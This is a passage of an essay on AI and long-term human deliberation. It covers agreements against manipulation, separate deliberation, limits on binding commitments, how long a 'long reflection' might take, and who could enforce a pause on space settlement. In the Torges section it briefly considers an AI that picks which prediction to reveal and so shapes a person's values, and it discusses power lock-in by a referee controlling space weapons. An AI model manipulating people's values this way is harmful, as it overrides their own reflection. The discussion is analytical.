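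An agreement needs terms that both sides can check, and manipulation is much harder to check than the number of missiles. Suppose Bob's preacher tells Alice's people that they will go to hell unless they convert. He is trying to frighten them, but if he believes it, he is also telling them what he considers the most important fact there is. A treaty that banned frightening people would silence him, while one that banned only lies would let through a cynic who preached the same sermon without believing it. To tell the sincere preacher from the cynic, Alice would need to know how Bob's side chose its preachers and trained its AI systems, and Bob may not want to show her.

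Dai wrote that in a sane civilisation many people would already be studying how to define manipulation and enforce agreements against it, but he believed almost nobody was. He thought the work could be very valuable because, if it succeeded, preventing the enormous losses that bad deliberation could cause might not require solving metaphilosophy. A society can agree on fair rules for a debate without a complete theory of what makes an argument good, just as courts manage without a complete theory of evidence.

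Christiano expected any such scheme to create losers. People with large advertising budgets would have a reason to use them before an agreement took effect. An agreement to pause competition would hurt whoever was ahead if it made AI or military power less valuable. He expected conflict between people who wanted a pause and people who preferred to let competition continue and keep deliberation separate from it.

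### Deliberating apart

If Alice and Bob can't agree on rules for talking to each other, they could deliberate separately and meet later. The main attraction is that one bad idea would be less likely to corrupt everyone. Suppose any group has a 20% chance of going badly wrong. If humanity deliberates as one group, there is a 20% chance that everyone goes wrong. If ten groups deliberate independently, two will go wrong on average, but the chance that all ten do is about one in ten million.

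The average loss is the same in both cases. Separation helps only if the eight sound groups can later persuade the other two, or at least avoid being persuaded by them. Christiano thought that if either side had turned hostile by then, they might find it very hard to negotiate in good faith until technology stopped advancing, because each could fear that the other had invented a new way to win. One remedy he suggested was for each side to join a new community, built for the purpose, whose origins both trusted.

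Each group would also have to control which outside messages reached its members. Whoever made that decision would have the same power as the leaders who kept objections away from the recruit on his weekend retreats. The people most at risk are children born into a group that has gone wrong, who never chose to join it. A right to leave would protect some of them, but only if they knew there was somewhere worth going. Access to outside information might not be enough to teach them this, since the students in Beijing had cheap ways to read foreign news and mostly did not use them.

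### Limits on binding commitments

Christiano was most inclined to restrict some kinds of binding commitment that AI might make possible. Suppose Otto, who wants monuments to his leader, orders his AI to build them forever and to ignore any later order to stop, including his own. Today such an order would soon fail, because Otto would die and his heirs could spend the money on something else. An AI could keep building for as long as it had resources. A limit on such commitments might require AI systems to refuse any order their owner could not later withdraw.

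Even an imperfect limit could help a lot. In the earlier example, a society had a one in three chance of eventually locking in a bad view. If a limit cut the chance of lock-in from 5% to 1% per generation, that overall chance would fall to one in eleven.

But people need some binding commitments to live in peace. Ruth would like Otto to promise never to attack her, and a promise he can withdraw next week would give her little security. Christiano faced this problem when he considered securing rights to space, which would require binding promises to respect property, fight no wars and divide the cosmos. He doubted that anyone could understand the situation well enough to agree on a division in advance. He thought it more realistic for people to agree on a process they would all defer to, with room to deal with surprises.

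A possible compromise is to let people make binding agreements about how they treat one another, but not about what later generations may value. Otto could then promise permanent peace but could not commit his descendants to monuments. These two kinds of agreement are not fully separable, because a permanent division of the galaxies would limit what later people could do, even if they were free to value whatever they liked.

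Such a limit would have to overrule dictators, but also a sincere majority that voted to make its values permanent. Christiano thought totalitarianism accounted for a small minority of this risk, and that it wasn't clear whether a totalitarian society would do worse in this respect than a global democracy. He called such restrictions "paternalistic". In a related discussion, he suggested that society could relax temporary restrictions once people had shown a fairly high standard of competence. Someone would then have to judge who met the standard.

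### Can AI speed up a change of values?

These arrangements would have to last for as long as people needed to reflect. In 2018 MacAskill suggested 10,000 years, or perhaps a million. By 2026 his *Viatopia* suggested that, with superintelligent AI, the process "might not need to last very long in calendar time". Stefan Torges traces this change in his Forethought essay *How long is the long reflection?* (November 2026). He has the impression that people in the field now take seriously a reflection lasting weeks or months.

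Torges thinks the shorter estimates confuse learning with becoming. Learning means getting more accurate factual beliefs, and AI could speed it up enormously by producing evidence and arguments in parallel. People would still need time to digest the results, but they could instead defer to the AI, as most people already defer to doctors and engineers. Becoming means changing what one values and how one decides, which Torges argues no one can do for someone else.

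Suppose an AI scans Ana's brain, simulates thousands of years of her reflection, and reports that she would come to value a particular crystal structure above everything else. She doesn't value it now, and hearing the report won't change that. A different method of reflection might have given a different answer, as Carlsmith argued about idealised values. Even if every method agreed, Ana would still have to decide whether those distant versions of herself should have authority over her. Torges compares this to asking a wise friend to make all one's decisions. One would still be choosing to obey the friend, even though she may well be wiser.

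Predicting Ana's choice does not solve the problem, because she will hear the prediction before she chooses. If she would have made the same choice anyway, the prediction has not helped her to decide. If she makes it only because she heard the prediction, the AI has influenced her without any reflection on her part. If she would defy every prediction, the AI can't truthfully give her one. Several predictions might also each come true if she heard them. For example, she might grow cynical if told that she will, but generous if told that instead. An AI that picks which prediction to reveal is then choosing her values for her, much like a recommender that makes its users easier to satisfy.

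Ana could hand the decision to an AI, but she would first have to choose which one. It might serve her present values, the values of her simulated self, or the moral truth if there is one. Torges thinks that even moral realists should mostly accept his argument. An AI might discover moral facts quickly, but Ana could find them repellent at first and not want to act on them, and she would still have to want to overcome that reaction.

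Torges is right that telling someone where reflection leads does not take her there. He also claims that the change requires experience and practice on the timescale of a human life, but some changes are much faster. Hitchens changed his mind about waterboarding almost as soon as he experienced it, and Lyu's participants changed how much weight they gave to moral rules after discussing a set of dilemmas with an AI.

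A better reason to go slowly is that people need time to find out whether a change is sound. In the contest between AI and human persuaders, most of the AI's effect on opinions had faded when researchers checked five to ten months later. If a society reflected with AI advisers for three months and then made an irreversible choice, it might be acting on opinions that would have faded by the following year. Faster AI would not shorten this wait, because the wait depends on how human opinions fade. The experiment measured opinions about policy, so it doesn't show how long people should wait after a change in their values, but it is a reason not to finish in weeks.

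### The case for a shorter reflection

MacAskill's goal of viatopia sets no fixed length for reflection, since a society can be on track for a near-best future whether it needs three months or three thousand years to get there. According to *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, a post that Torges quotes, deliberation might be over in months, or it might take thousands of years if human decision-makers insist on doing all of it themselves and won't defer to AI advisers.

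One argument for deferring to AI is that many moral disputes rest on disputed facts, which AI could help to settle. Torges accepts this argument when it comes to learning. He expects people to defer to AI on factual questions partly because it will keep being right, and partly because those who defer quickly will do better than those who don't. The second reason should worry anyone who shares Christiano's concern about competition, because people who defer to avoid falling behind have not decided that the AI deserves their trust. The habit may also spread from factual questions to moral ones.

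Another argument is that nobody can avoid handing the future to someone. Torges fears that after thousands of years of reflection our future selves would seem alien to us and would want worlds that we neither understand nor care about. But if we refuse to defer to them, our present values, with any mistakes as bad as Aristotle's defence of slavery, will shape the future. An alien conclusion might be corrupt or an improvement, and Torges's argument gives us no way to tell which. He says we will have to judge an AI mentor as we judge human mentors, by its methods and the quality of the relationship. He adds that auditing the AI would leave the same problem, because someone would have to judge the audit.

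In 2021, Christiano thought explosive economic growth was likely within 50 to 100 years, and possibly much sooner. He wanted technology to advance quickly, and hoped people would use it to end hunger and disease but change themselves gradually, by talking, refining their norms and raising new generations. He wrote that being able to make a person much smarter does not mean one needs to. He expected people to let an AI work out what they would want only many years after this first became possible, once everyone was ready.

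He was less sure that they would have the time. He had imagined ten years or more of ordinary human deliberation, perhaps up to a generation, before anyone settled space, but when a commenter pressed him he admitted that this "might just not be realistic". His best guess, which he did not consider especially likely, was that people would quickly agree to protect those who wanted to go slowly, who could then take years or decades to decide what to do with their share. This would let Ana and a more impatient neighbour each choose their own pace, but Ana would depend on promises from people and AI systems that had moved far ahead of her.

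### Who would run a long reflection?

Delaying space settlement may sacrifice little of the future's value. Christiano estimated that each year of delay would lose about a billionth of it. At that rate, 10,000 years of reflection would lose 0.001%, and a million years would lose only 0.1%. He guessed that bad deliberation would lose about 20% of the future's value, so a long reflection would be worthwhile if it prevented even a small fraction of that loss.

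Keeping the peace for that long is much harder. If the agreement to wait had a 0.1% chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 97% chance of lasting 30 years and a 37% chance of lasting 1,000, but less than one chance in 20,000 of lasting 10,000 years. For a 90% chance of lasting 10,000 years, the yearly risk would have to be about one in 95,000. No political institution has a record that justifies such confidence. This supports Stocker's doubt that people could sustain a long reflection, and it is a stronger reason for haste than what is lost by waiting.

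Someone would also have to stop people from leaving for space before the pause ended. *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?*, another Forethought article from 2026, estimates that space-based weapons able to destroy rockets as they launched would cost a country about $150–390 billion. That figure assumes that rockets launch from fixed sites, as they do today. Rivals might respond by launching many rockets at once, attacking the weapons or threatening war on Earth. The article is about a country that wants space for itself, but a referee enforcing a pause could use the same weapons, and could then keep space for itself too. The article gives about a 5% chance that an early lead in space would let one power dominate everyone else.

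Carlsmith fears that a power able to suppress dangerous values could become a tyranny, and that concern therefore applies to the long reflection too. Several countries could share control of the weapons so that none could use them alone. But if each of them had a veto, they might be unable to act when someone broke the agreement, and citizens of countries without a veto would have little protection.

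Even an honest referee could enforce conformity. If the result of a worldwide debate will bind everyone permanently, each faction has a strong reason to control who may speak and what counts as manipulation. Hanson's worry about cultural drift also becomes more serious, because a single worldwide process would have even less to weed out bad changes than a few large cultures do. Separate groups would preserve more variety, but they would face the difficulties with meeting again that Christiano described.

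Stagnation is a danger too, because people learn about values partly by trying new ways of living. Nobody knows what a society that includes digital minds would be like, and it may be impossible to find out without creating some. But people cannot simply undo the creation of a being that can suffer or that has a claim to go on existing. A strict ban on irreversible steps would therefore rule out creating digital minds, and people might debate the question for centuries without the experience they need to answer it.

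A narrower pause would stop only the largest irreversible steps, such as claiming other star systems, and allow small experiments with volunteers. It would need less policing and leave most people free to live as they liked. Someone would still have to decide which steps to forbid, and the people who most wanted to take those steps would have good reason to dispute the decision.
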